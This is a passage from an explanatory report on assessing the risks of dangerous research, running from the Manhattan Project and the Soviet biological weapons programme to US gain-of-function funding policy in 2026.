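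Applying the figure of 1.27 to a virus laboratory or a collider would be wrong. A drug company usually has far more money at stake than a physicist, and it may test drugs that are more likely to work. Trials also count outcomes in patients, whereas a risk assessor has to guess at events that have never happened, which could leave more room for bias, but nobody has measured how much. Even within medicine, nineteen papers on the size of drugs' effects reported their data too differently to combine, according to Global Family Doctor's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes*.

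The results on harmful side effects are the closest comparison, because they too concern danger. Sponsored trials were 1.37 times as likely to report favourable results on harms, but the confidence interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so we can't tell from these data whether sponsorship made a difference. The drug evidence gives good reason to suspect judges with a stake in the outcome in general, but much weaker reason to think they understate danger.

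### What outsiders may not know

People with no stake in the experiment may not understand it. CERN says half the world's particle physicists come there for their research, and Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, doubts that anyone could find leading experts with no ties to the rest of the field. Some of the necessary knowledge may not exist yet. Before the collider was turned on, for example, the reviewers would have liked to know whether black holes evaporate, which the collider itself might show.

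Outsiders can also be hard to assess. In August 2008 Rainer Plaga, an astrophysicist working as a German civil servant, argued that the evidence from white dwarfs left some risk, and suggested raising the collider's energy gradually. Giddings and Mangano replied within 19 days that his model was inconsistent, but ignored his separate argument about smaller black holes. Few people outside their field could tell whether they had no good answer or thought the point too weak to deserve one.

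But finding a mistake often takes less knowledge than designing the experiment. The error about 500 million years was in elementary probability. Kent himself had overstated one of the Brookhaven limits by a factor of two, and corrected it in 2015 after Johnson, the law professor, questioned the figure. A critic also doesn't have to be completely independent. Kent is a theoretical physicist, and CERN gave him financial support while he wrote his criticism, but he didn't need the collider to open on time.

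Ord and colleagues suggest dividing the work between a "blue" team that tries to assess the risk objectively and a "red" team that tries to show that the danger is real, with each then criticising the other. The red team would need access to the laboratory's records and staff, as outside assessors of AI companies do. Insiders could then supply the facts without being the final judges of them. Johnson would give courts a similar role. A judge who can't follow the physics can still ask how new the theory is, how often the safety argument has changed, and what the reviewers stood to lose. He takes no position on whether a court should have stopped the collider, and a judge who relied only on such questions might well stop a harmless experiment.

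Deciding how much risk is acceptable takes a different kind of knowledge, and insiders have no special authority on that question. Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the Manhattan Project, reportedly said he would have called off the first atomic test if the chance of a global catastrophe had been above three in a million. Hans Bethe, who worked on the calculations, thought Compton had made the figure up. Kent argues that matching Britain's policy on radiation hazards would require a risk below about one in a million billion per year, even without counting future generations. He wants the limit agreed before anyone proposes a particular experiment, so that nobody can adjust it to suit that experiment.

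Some people at CERN and Brookhaven considered an easier test, under which an experiment is acceptable if it is less likely than an asteroid to end humanity. Fouchier similarly wrote that the next flu pandemic was far more likely to come from nature than from a laboratory. Kent objects that an existing danger doesn't excuse adding an avoidable one. He points out that everyone will die of something, but an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year would get little sympathy if it used that as a defense.

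## Do the people and the purpose change the danger?

Neither Fouchier nor his critics included the researchers' motives in their calculations, because they were estimating accidents in laboratories where everyone meant well. A few historical episodes show what can happen when the purpose or the people change. None isolates the effect of that change, since a state that wants a weapon also tends to keep more secrets and work on a larger scale.

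### The atomic bomb after the German threat

The scientists who first urged Britain and the United States to build an atomic bomb feared that Hitler would get one. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015) points out that Compton had no access to intelligence about Germany and assumed that its scientists had reached the same conclusions. His fear seems to have been genuine, but it also helped his case for speeding up his work. At about the same time, the Germans decided that a bomb would take more effort than they could spare.

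By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was not making progress toward a bomb. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, replied that he couldn't rely on this while any doubt remained. In November 1944 the head of an Allied mission searching German laboratories and documents concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon. The Manhattan Project continued anyway, and its aim shifted from deterring a German bomb to using an American one against Japan, which had none.

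The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist who left Los Alamos over this. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a memoir he published in 1985, he recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, then American allies. The remark shocked him, but he told a contributor to The New York Review of Books that he decided to leave only when he heard that Germany had no large-scale project. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. According to *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013), his papers contradict parts of his story, so the details may be unreliable.

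Rotblat asked colleagues why they had stayed. Most often they said they were curious to see whether the calculations would prove right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He believed most scientists on the project were content to let somebody else decide how to use their work. So many of them stayed for reasons other than the one that had brought them to Los Alamos.

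His departure can hardly have delayed the bomb. If a project needs 1,000 equally useful scientists for three years, losing one of them adds about a day. He might have had more effect by persuading others, but security officials threatened to arrest him if he told colleagues why he was leaving. He had to say he was worried about his wife in Poland. Researchers who resign from AI companies in protest today can usually explain why.

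Other scientists objected later, as a group. In June 1945 seven members of the Chicago laboratory sent the government *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), which proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. They argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for an agreement on nuclear weapons. They expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later. But they had no power to act on this foresight. An aide to the Secretary of War falsely told James Franck that the Secretary was out of town, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. A panel of four leading project scientists, including Compton and Robert Oppenheimer, then advised that they saw no acceptable alternative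 to using the bomb directly.

On 17 July 1945, the day after the first test, Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues signed *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), which asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused detailed surrender terms. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), the army stopped the petition from circulating at Oak Ridge, where many people were willing to sign it. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer persuaded Edward Teller not to pass it round. Groves held it until August, and neither Truman nor the Secretary of War saw it. Few of the signers worked on weapons after the war, because many couldn't get security clearance and others didn't want to do that work.

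These refusals and protests didn't stop the bomb or change how the United States used it. They did have a lasting effect, since Rotblat later helped found the Pugwash conferences, but nobody can measure how much those reduced the danger. The dissenters also had little power by the time they objected. Fear of Germany had been a decent reason to start, but once the project existed, the people who controlled it could give it a new purpose without asking the people who had built it.

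### Biopreparat

A mistaken belief about a rival also helped sustain the Soviet biological weapons programme. President Nixon ended the American programme in November 1969, but Zilinskas (2016) reports in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that Soviet weapons scientists had to attend briefings where the KGB told them it was continuing. Until the White House found out in 1971, American agencies encouraged this belief by using a double agent to tell Soviet intelligence, falsely, that a secret programme had survived. After interviewing former Soviet officials, Leitenberg (2014) concluded in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the deception hadn't influenced their government's decision.

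Some of the pressure came from scientists who wanted money. Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West's, and the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, an adviser to the Politburo, wanted to catch up. He supposedly said that the Communist Party would pay nothing for ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas isn't certain the quotation is genuine, but nearly all the former weapons scientists who spoke to him and Leitenberg said Ovchinnikov did the most to win support for the programme. Several thought he had no personal interest in weapons. This is good evidence for the view that funders come first, because a man who may have cared mainly about biology promoted germ warfare to fund it.

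At the end of 1971, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme, including a new, supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation called Biopreparat. In April 1972, the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons. The first British draft would also have banned research and allowed on-site inspections, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions. When the treaty came into force in March 1975, the Soviet programme was already violating it, and no one had the right to inspect Soviet sites.

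The West learned the programme's scale from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, fled to Britain in October 1989, and Biopreparat's deputy head, Ken Alibek, left in 1992. Alibek (1998), in *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations*, told the US Congress that he had been responsible for about 32,000 employees and 40 facilities, and that a total of more than 60,000 people had worked on biological weapons. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* also relies on Alibek but gives 40,000 for Biopreparat and 70,000 for the whole programme. These figures are rough and depend partly on one man's memory. But Leitenberg's count of 40 to 50 facilities across several ministries is also evidence of an enormous operation.

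Civilian research can hide weapons work because the same experiment can serve either purpose. Alibek testified that in the late 1980s he oversaw a plan to move the Soviet Union's official smallpox collection to an institute that was secretly doing weapons research on the virus. Under the plan, legitimate studies there would provide cover for the weapons work, and the scientists would tell anyone who asked that they were developing vaccines. An inspector who had only a list of experiments might well have believed them.

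Exposure didn't end the programme quickly. British and American leaders and officials raised it with the Soviet government as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991, and Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied it, though he knew it was true. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992. Three military laboratories were still closed to foreign inspectors in 2014, according to Leitenberg, and later Russian officials have again called the programme purely defensive.

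### The Sverdlovsk release

In April and May 1979, dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk died of anthrax, a bacterial disease that mostly affects livestock. Officials blamed contaminated meat. Two Soviet doctors presented this explanation in the United States in 1988. Some of the American scientists who later disproved it found it plausible at the time, but wanted more evidence.

Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues went to the city in 1992 and 1993 to find that evidence, and published their findings in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994). The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so they reconstructed the outbreak from a list of families due compensation, gravestones, pathologists' notes, and interviews with survivors and relatives. They mapped where 66 patients had probably spent their days in the first week of April. Almost all had been in a narrow strip about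 4 kilometres long, from a military microbiology facility to the southern edge of the city.

Some of the best evidence came from the apparent exceptions. Nine patients lived and normally worked outside the affected part of the city, but five of them had attended army reserve classes inside the strip that week. The classes began on Monday 2 April, when the wind blew from the military facility along the strip. It seldom did so again that month. Sheep and cattle died in six villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Bad meat could hardly have produced this pattern, and Meselson and colleagues concluded that anthrax had escaped into the air from the facility.

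Investigators identified 66 people who died and 11 who survived. The government's compensation list had 68 names, but preserved tissue from three of them didn't support a diagnosis of anthrax, and one unidentified victim wasn't on the list. The true toll might be somewhat higher, given what happened to the records. Infection Control Today attributes the release to a faulty filter at a plant that produced anthrax spores.

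### Whether secrecy and military aims made it worse

Secrecy probably led to more deaths in Sverdlovsk. Doctors did not confirm that the disease was anthrax until 11 April, nine days after the release. Of the 62 victims whose date of death Meselson and colleagues could establish, 41 died after that day. If the military had known of the leak and warned the city at once, doctors could have given antibiotics to people downwind before they fell ill. Instead, newspapers and posters told residents to avoid uninspected meat. No one can say how many of the 41 an early warning would have saved, but they all lived for more than a week after the release and could have been treated in that time.

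A peaceful purpose doesn't prevent this kind of accident. In the summer of 2019, a livestock vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant, and its exhaust carried live *Brucella* bacteria over the neighbourhood. More than 10,000 people tested positive. Officials reported no deaths. The main reason is that brucellosis rarely kills, whereas inhaled anthrax usually does without prompt treatment. The local authorities disclosed the cause within months, but the Soviet Union never disclosed the cause of its anthrax leak.

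Military aims made the organism more dangerous. According to Alibek, the American weapons programme had required a vaccine or treatment for every disease it studied, to protect its own staff, while Soviet planners preferred diseases that nobody could prevent or cure. Weapons makers also need far more of a pathogen than scientists studying it do. A university laboratory with a few vials of anthrax could have infected its own workers, but it probably couldn't have killed people several kilometres away.

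The people in a weapons institute may be doing protective work when something goes wrong. Zilinskas describes how Abram Berlin, the deputy director of a Soviet military institute, unknowingly caught plague in 1937 while developing a vaccine. He travelled to Moscow to report on his progress and infected two other people. All three died. The Kremlin responded by moving the institute to an island, which was a sensible precaution against another accident regardless of the purpose of the research.

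Secrecy and military aims made the work in Sverdlovsk more dangerous than similar open work, at least in how much harm a leak could do. It is much harder to tell whether they also made leaks more frequent, because soldiers can enforce safety rules strictly but can also order a technician to keep a production line running.

### Skill, access and intent

When the Soviet programme shrank in the 1990s, its scientists still had their skills. *Bioweapons from Russia* reports that Igor Domaradskij, who had directed one of the institutes, offered his services to the Chinese embassy in March 1992 because he was desperate for work, but got no reply. Iran later offered some former weapons scientists as much as $5,000 a month, when even senior ones earned about $100, if they were paid at all. Foreign governments and companies responded with research grants of $400 to $700 a month for peaceful work. Most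 of the scientists seem to have turned the Iranians down, partly because they didn't want to leave home, though colleagues said at least five had gone. Writing fifteen years later, Leitenberg judged that almost nothing had spread from the programme. This fits Sundaram's claim that it matters who scientists are, since the remaining danger depended largely on what several thousand underpaid people decided to do.

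People with terrible intentions often lack the skills to carry them out. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to cause mass deaths, had plenty of money, and recruited scientists, including a biologist who had done graduate work at Kyoto University. From 1990 its members tried to make biological weapons. In 1993 they sprayed anthrax from the roof of a building in Tokyo. Neighbours complained about the smell, but nobody is known to have caught the disease. Later genetic tests showed that the cult had used a vaccine strain. It did better with chemical weapons, and its 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people. Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed imprisoned members for a 2011 report, *Aum Shinrikyo*, concluded that the cult found chemical weapons easier to master than biological ones.

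The anthrax letters of 2001 did much more harm with far fewer people. Somebody posted anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Twenty-two people fell ill, and five of them died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had spent decades on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, and that he had acted alone. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case.

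The scientific evidence against him was also weaker than the FBI had suggested. Investigators had traced the spores to a flask in his care by comparing rare genetic variants. At the FBI's request, a committee of the US National Academies reviewed the laboratory work. In 2011 it found that the results were consistent with the spores having come from that flask, but that science alone couldn't establish their origin. The committee didn't assess the rest of the FBI's case, such as Ivins's late hours in the laboratory, and took no position on his guilt.

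If the FBI was right, one trained insider with a good laboratory achieved what Aum Shinrikyo, a rich cult, couldn't. He also did it from a laboratory at Fort Detrick whose purpose was to protect people from anthrax, so anyone judging the laboratory by its mission would have missed the danger. The cult's failure is only partly reassuring, because it shows that skill was scarce in the 1990s, and techniques tend to get easier.

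### Checking the people

American laboratories try to keep dangerous people away from dangerous pathogens in two stages. Anyone who wants access to organisms on a federal list must first pass an FBI check of criminal, immigration and other records. The law bars several groups, including people convicted of serious crimes and users of illegal drugs. For the most dangerous organisms, the laboratory must also judge whether the person is suitable and keep watching for signs of trouble. The army's version, a personnel reliability programme, adds medical records, interviews and drug tests.

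Such checks depend on somebody reading the records. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts that studied Ivins's medical history found a long record of serious mental illness, which would have disqualified him from a security clearance if the army had known about it. He had given officials permission to see the records, but no one followed up properly. He also seemed helpful and rather likeable to many colleagues.

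Even a much better check would mostly flag innocent people if attackers are rare. Suppose 10,000 people work with dangerous pathogens and one would misuse them. A very good test might catch that person 90% of the time and wrongly flag only 1% of the others. It would then flag about 100 innocent people, so anyone flagged would have less than a 1% chance of being the attacker. The field would lose many good scientists if it excluded everyone flagged, and keeping most of them would require somebody's further judgement. In 2009 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which later reviewed the bird flu papers, advised against a compulsory national reliability programme, partly because there was little evidence that such programmes could predict who was dangerous.

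Officials may also test for the wrong thing. When Rotblat asked to leave Los Alamos, security officers produced a file claiming that he planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. They conceded that most of it was invented. The editor of Szilard's petition found lists in the archives that sorted its signers into "Important" and "Not Important", and infers that officials used the lists to retaliate. A loyalty check would have kept Pasechnik and Alibek out of Biopreparat, and the West might then have learned much less about it.

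Strict security doesn't stop people with ordinary motives either. Domaradskij's memoir describes a scientist who moved from the military laboratory in Sverdlovsk to a Biopreparat institute in 1984 and stole a sample of a dangerous strain to finish his doctorate. A biochemical marker exposed him, but senior officials reportedly covered up the theft. Reasonable screening would not have flagged him for wanting a degree. Requiring people to work in pairs and counting the samples would have had a better chance of stopping him, and neither requires anyone to guess who is dangerous.

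### Counting accidents

Published accident counts are a patchy basis for comparing institutions. In *Laboratory-associated infections* (1976), the microbiologist Robert Pike compiled 3,921 cases of laboratory infection from around the world. About 59% occurred in research laboratories and 17% in diagnostic ones, with the rest in teaching, manufacturing or places he couldn't classify. This doesn't show that research was more dangerous, because Pike didn't know how many people worked in each type of laboratory. He could link fewer than a fifth of the infections to a known accident.

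More recent counts are smaller. Stuart Blacksell and colleagues, in *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, found published reports of 309 infected people, eight of whom died, and 16 pathogen escapes. American laboratories that hold listed pathogens must report every possible release, and between 2004 and 2010 they filed 727 reports of theft, loss or release. These included 11 infections, none of which was fatal or spread to anyone else. Lipsitch and Inglesby took their count of four infections in high-containment facilities from these records.

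SARS, a coronavirus disease, killed nearly 800 people in 2003. Within a year of the end of that outbreak, the virus escaped from three kinds of institution. A student caught it at a government environmental laboratory in Singapore, a military scientist caught it in Taiwan, and two researchers caught it at China's national virology institute in Beijing. Only the Beijing infections spread. Seven other people caught the disease, and one of them died. Researchers in all three places were trying to understand or fight disease, and the infections occurred at both military and civilian institutions.

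Fort Detrick is unusual because we can compare two purposes at one site. While the army developed biological weapons there, from 1943 to 1969, it recorded 456 infections among the staff and three deaths, or about 17 infections a year. From 1989 to 2002, when the work was defensive, doctors confirmed five infections, or fewer than one every two years. The change of purpose may not explain the drop, because the later laboratory also had better safety cabinets and vaccines, and different numbers of staff doing different work. The army's openness about its old infections is also unusual, and nobody has a comparable record for Biopreparat or for most private companies.

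Under-reporting can easily make the more dangerous of two laboratories look safer. If a public laboratory has ten infections and reports eight, while a secret one has twenty and reports two, the public laboratory will look four times as dangerous when it is really half as dangerous. Workers may hide mistakes to protect their jobs, and many never realise that they caught an illness at work. Countries also have different rules on what to report, so governments that refuse to fund risky research in particular countries are relying more on judgement about those countries' laboratories than on accident rates.

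### Separating the actor from the experiment

Lipsitch and Inglesby multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it starts a pandemic. The first depends mostly on the people and the institution, and the second depends mostly on the organism, and therefore on the experiment. If a careful laboratory has a 0.1% chance of an escape each year and works on a virus that would cause a pandemic in one escape out of ten, its yearly chance of causing a pandemic is 1 in 10,000. If a careless laboratory with a 5% chance of an escape did the same work, its chance would be 1 in 200. But if the careless laboratory worked only on anthrax, which doesn't pass from person to person, an escape might kill many people nearby but would have almost no chance of starting a pandemic.

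The people doing an experiment can therefore make this danger many times greater or smaller, but only if the experiment could cause a catastrophe at all. Officials who want to prevent pandemics should first ask what a laboratory is making, and then how well it is run. Purpose affects the answer to the first question, because it influences which organisms people choose and how much they grow. A rule based on the experiment will account for some of that influence even if the researchers lie about their aims, as Biopreparat did.

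The risk of deliberate harm depends much more on who is involved than the risk of accidental harm does, and the danger from nuclear weapons depends even more on who controls them. An escaped virus can spread without anyone's decision, but apart from accidents and false alarms, a bomb destroys a city only if somebody decides to use it. The scientists who built the first bombs found that this decision wasn't theirs.

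## What outside rules have done: pathogen research in the United States

American officials have written rules about pathogen experiments and rules about who may do them. Nearly all of these rules depend on federal funding. Since 2014 the government has stopped funding the riskiest virus experiments, resumed with an extra review, and then stopped again.

### From a pause to a ban

In 2014, three years after the ferret experiments with bird flu, the US government paused federal funding for work that could make the viruses behind influenza, or behind the coronavirus diseases SARS and MERS, more harmful or contagious. NIH lifted the pause in December 2017. Proposals to make such viruses more dangerous would then go through an extra review before the final funding decision, according to The Verge Today's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017).

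In 2024 the government combined its separate 2012 and 2014 policies on dual-use research into one. The new policy's two categories were dual-use research "of concern" and pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. NIH made applicants responsible for judging whether their own work fell into either category. If it did, their institution needed a committee to review it.

This arrangement hardly had time to work. NIH explained it to applicants in January 2025, and on 5 May President Trump signed the executive order requiring a replacement. NIH followed with notices in May and June, including *Implementation Update* (2025). In a passage that the University of Maine quoted to its researchers, NIH said it would end support for dangerous gain-of-function research by foreign entities in countries of concern or countries without adequate oversight, and would suspend all other support for such research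 at least until the new policy was in place.

### The experiments the 2026 policy bans

Under the United States Government policy of 20 July 2026, an experiment with a biological agent counts as dangerous gain-of-function research if it meets two conditions. It must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes:

- making the agent more harmful
- disrupting immunity, or a vaccine's effectiveness, against it
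- making it resist treatment or escape detection
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

The experiment must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as heavy losses to farming or an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals. Federal agencies cannot fund research that meets both conditions.

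The ban is not absolute. Officials add in a footnote that some of this research will help produce vaccines and treatments, and that reviewers should weigh this benefit against the possible harm. Two reviewers who agree about how dangerous a virus would be could therefore classify the experiment differently because one expects more benefit from the vaccine.

Earlier policies had relied on lists of pathogens. A list is easy to follow, but it leaves out dangers that nobody has thought of. Mousepox, for example, would have been unlikely to appear on a list of threats to people. The new definition could cover an experiment on any organism, but only if somebody foresees what the experiment might do, and the mousepox researchers didn't foresee their result.

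The policy treats "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research differently, letting agencies fund it after an independent review. Such research could produce one of the seven outcomes but doesn't aim at it or run a substantial risk of it. To count as "potential", the research must have what experts consider "a non-trivial likelihood" of producing the outcome, but officials don't say whether that means 1% or 20%. A 1% chance might well seem trivial to a scientist whose experiments usually fail, but less so to somebody worried about a pandemic.

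### One proposal from start to finish

Suppose a virologist at an American university wants an NIH grant to learn how a bird flu virus might become resistant to a common antiviral drug, so that doctors could recognise resistant strains early.

The researcher has to classify the proposal herself before she submits it. NIH can't fund her if she plans to make a resistant version of a virus that might spread among people, so she redesigns the study around a weakened strain that she thinks is very unlikely to cause an outbreak. Because she still can't rule out a dangerous result, she attests in writing that the research belongs in the "potential" category.

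She then works with her university's review committee to write an initial comparison of the risks and benefits. The committee must have at least five members who know enough biology to judge the work, and none may have a conflict of interest. The application names everyone with a substantial role, including collaborators abroad, and a designated university official certifies that it is truthful.

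If NIH is interested in funding the study, she and the committee write a full assessment of its risks and benefits and a plan to keep the research from becoming the prohibited kind. NIH passes both to a single review body that serves all the federal agencies. Its members are officials and outside experts in fields from microbiology to ethics and law enforcement. They should reply within 90 days where practicable. Agency heads can ask for a faster review if the research is needed in a declared emergency or is critical to national security.

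The review body makes a recommendation, and NIH decides. If NIH awards the grant, the university committee checks at least once a year that she is following the plan, and NIH must approve any changes to it. If the weakened virus turns out to be more dangerous than she expected and may meet the definition of banned research, she has to stop immediately and tell NIH within 24 hours. The mousepox researchers would have had the same duty once they saw their results, if they recognised what the results meant.

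Most of this depends on her first answer. If she had attested that her study carried no such risk, she would have avoided the assessment and the wait for the review body. NIH staff are supposed to look for research that applicants have wrongly classified, but they would be relying on her description of the study, much as the bird flu reviewers relied on Fouchier's.

The review body may also audit up to 25% of negative attestations each year. If it audited a random 25%, somebody who submitted one false attestation a year for four years would have a 68% chance (1 − 0.75^4) of being audited at least once. But the reviewers don't have to audit anybody, and auditing 25% could take a lot of staff. If applicants filed 20,000 negative attestations a year, the reviewers would have to do 5,000 audits, or about 20 every working day.

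### Penalties

The penalties are heavy enough to affect behaviour even if audits are rare. A scientist who breaks the rules can lose her current grants and become ineligible for federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Agencies may treat her violation as her university's and penalise the whole institution in the same way. Funding contracts will also make compliance a condition of payment under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover several times what it lost to a false claim.

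The scientist and her university have different incentives. She might be tempted to answer no in a doubtful case, because she would save months and the chance that anyone would find out is modest. But suppose her university receives $300 million a year in federal life sciences funding. Losing it for five years would cost $1.5 billion, so a 1 in 1,000 chance of that is an expected loss of $1.5 million. This could easily be more than the university gains from one borderline grant, so its officials may prefer that she study something else.

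Heavy penalties can therefore make universities supervise dangerous work properly, but can also make them give up useful work that the government meant to allow. The penalties may also discourage honesty. Because scientists can be punished for failing to recognise and report an unexpected danger, they have a good reason to report it, but a scientist who has already missed the 24-hour deadline has a strong reason to stay quiet.

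### Countries and people of concern

For research abroad, the policy depends much more on who does the work and where. Agencies may not fund life sciences research in a "country of concern", or research outside the United States by an institution or individual of concern. The policy defines life sciences research to include every branch of biology so, read literally, the ban would stop an American grant from paying for a study of harmless plants in one of these countries.

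The government was due to publish a list of these entities. Under the 2024 policy, NIH's list of countries had included Cuba, Syria, Venezuela, and China (including Hong Kong and Macau). For research in all other countries, agencies must judge whether the institution meets American biosafety and biosecurity standards.

A ban of this kind is easy to apply because officials can find out where a laboratory is much more easily than what its experiments might produce. It may also keep American money out of places where nobody can inspect the work, and Biopreparat shows why that matters. But a laboratory's location is a poor guide to how dangerous a particular experiment is. The plant study could not cause a pandemic in any country, but a careless American laboratory could if it worked with the wrong virus. The ban on individuals also applies only to research abroad, so it would not cover the work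 of someone on the list who moved to a laboratory in Boston, though other security rules might.

### Private money and computer models

The policy's power over privately funded research depends on whether the institution doing it receives federal money. A university that receives federal life sciences money must check all its biological research against the definitions, including projects that a company or charity pays for. Once a year, it must report any of those privately funded projects that are dangerous or potentially dangerous to its main federal funder. Officials "strongly" encourage the university to develop plans to stop the dangerous ones, but they ban only federal funding for them. A company without any federal money doesn't have to report such work, and closing that gap would take a new law.

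Some older rules do apply to everyone. After the attacks of 2001, Congress passed laws that regulate who may possess, use and transfer "select agents", a list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins. A private company that wants to keep anthrax must register with the government, no matter who pays for the research. The gap therefore mainly concerns dangerous changes to organisms that aren't on the list.

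Purely computational research is also mostly outside the ban. Scientists with a federal grant may develop software that designs new forms of biological agents, as long as no entity of concern is involved. The policy applies once they propose to make or modify an agent based on the design. This distinction makes some sense, because a computer file can't accidentally infect anyone. But a published design could reach someone who wants to build it, and the policy's definition of serious harm includes dangerous information. For now, the White House science office is to convene a group to monitor the field.

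### What has taken effect

The policy sets two different deadlines for agencies to issue guidance. Its opening section gives them 180 days, until 16 January 2027. A later section gives them 120 days, until 17 November 2026, to issue guidance to research institutions, which explains why CIDRAP reported that the policy was due to take effect in mid-November. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) also gives 120 days for the guidance, and 90 days, until 18 October, for creating the review body. Universities have until mid-January to set up their committees and begin training their staff.

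In mid-November the new system still wasn't operating at NIH. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes with NIH notices as late as 16 November, included no NIH guidance on the policy. It still described the research as paused and advised institutions to keep watching for instructions.

The pause matters because the new policy is supposed to let some of this research resume. NIH says it can process the projects it has flagged as potentially dangerous once the guidance and the review body are in place. Until then they stay suspended, some since the spring or summer of 2025. So the rules in force have been stricter than the new policy for well over a year. If one of these projects would have helped to produce a vaccine, the delay has harmed patients, even if reviewers eventually approve the project.

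A control on purchases has made more progress. Harvard Medical School reports that on 13 November 2026 NIH issued guidance on a national policy for screening orders of synthetic genetic material. Federally funded researchers must start buying this material only from suppliers that follow the policy by 13 July 2027, and must do the same for the machines that make it by 11 October 2027. The policy resembles the clearinghouse that Caplan and colleagues proposed, and it doesn't depend on scientists to judge their own work. However, it places the duty on federally funded buyers, so a supplier could still ignore it and sell to everyone else.

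### A board with binding powers

The *Risky Research Review Act* would take the final decision on funding high-risk projects away from the agencies that fund research. Under the version on the U.S. Senate's calendar, a new Life Sciences Research Security Board would decide by majority vote whether an agency could fund such a project, and the agency would have to comply. The board could also set the minimum level of containment and other safety and security requirements.

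The president would appoint the board's nine members: five scientists, two national security experts, a biosafety expert and an executive director, who would also be a scientist. None could have worked for the federal government in the previous three years. The president could remove them only for specific reasons, such as neglect of duty. This would make the board much more independent than the July policy's review body, which the funding agencies set up and which may include serving officials.

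Unlike the July policy, the bill doesn't list outcomes that would automatically rule out a grant. The board would compare risks and benefits, and would have to consider whether scientists could get the same benefits more safely. The bird flu virologist might be able to keep her original experiment if she persuaded five of the nine members that weaker strains wouldn't answer her question.

The board could also examine classified research, which would give outsiders a view of some secret government projects. But an agency could request a quick review of work that addressed a public health emergency or a specific national security concern. If the board hadn't decided within 15 days, the agency could fund the project temporarily. An agency that wanted to avoid scrutiny would therefore have a reason to call its project urgent.

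Applicants would again classify their own research, this time under penalty of perjury. The board could choose to review projects that applicants had classified as safe, and agencies would have to notify it of every life sciences grant at least 30 days in advance. The board would have up to $30 million a year and up to 25 staff besides its members. That might be enough to judge a few dozen dangerous projects thoroughly, but the staff could look only briefly at thousands of other grants.

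The bill has advanced in committee but not on the floor. A Senate committee approved it by 11 votes to 2 in July 2025, with Ruben Gallego and Andy Kim opposed, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) in *Senate Committee Advances Risky Research and Royalty Transparency Bills*. The same committee had approved an earlier version by 8 to 1 in 2024, according to AAMC's *Senate Committee Advances Risky Research Review Act*. But in June 2026, Congress Docket's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025) showed no Senate action after September 2025 and no action on the House version since its introduction. Unless both chambers pass the bill before this Congress ends in January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it.

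Morgan Griffith, who sponsors the House version, said in a statement released by Senator Rand Paul's office that NIH had proved "not capable of properly reviewing risky research applications". An independent board would avoid a funder's conflict of interest but, like the July policy, could block only federal funding.

### The draft biosafety policy

NIH's draft of August 2026 deals with ordinary laboratory safety and would cover much more research. The present guidelines, which grew out of the Asilomar conference, apply to recombinant and synthetic genetic material. A laboratory that grows an unaltered natural virus from a patient's sample can fall outside them, though the SARS escapes show that natural viruses also infect laboratory workers. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would extend the rules to natural pathogens that cause human disease, and to toxins and infectious proteins.

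The draft would also apply to all biomedical laboratory research with biohazards at any institution that receives NIH funding, no matter who pays for the research. A university with NIH funding would therefore have to meet NIH's safety requirements even for a virus project funded by a company, whereas the July policy mostly requires it to report such work. The draft would not cover institutions without NIH funding, and NIH has asked the public how to encourage them to comply voluntarily.

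Under the proposed rules (NIH, 2026), institutions would have to assure NIH in writing that they will comply, and NIH would approve each assurance for four years. Institutions would also report confirmed and possible laboratory infections, releases that might endanger the community, and any incident at the two highest containment levels. A standard form for these reports could eventually make accident counts much easier to compare. NIH also wants to remove "red tape" for low-risk research, which would give safety committees more time for dangerous research.

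The public comment period closed on 19 October, and NIH was still considering the draft in November. The rules would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version.

### The dispute over the July policy

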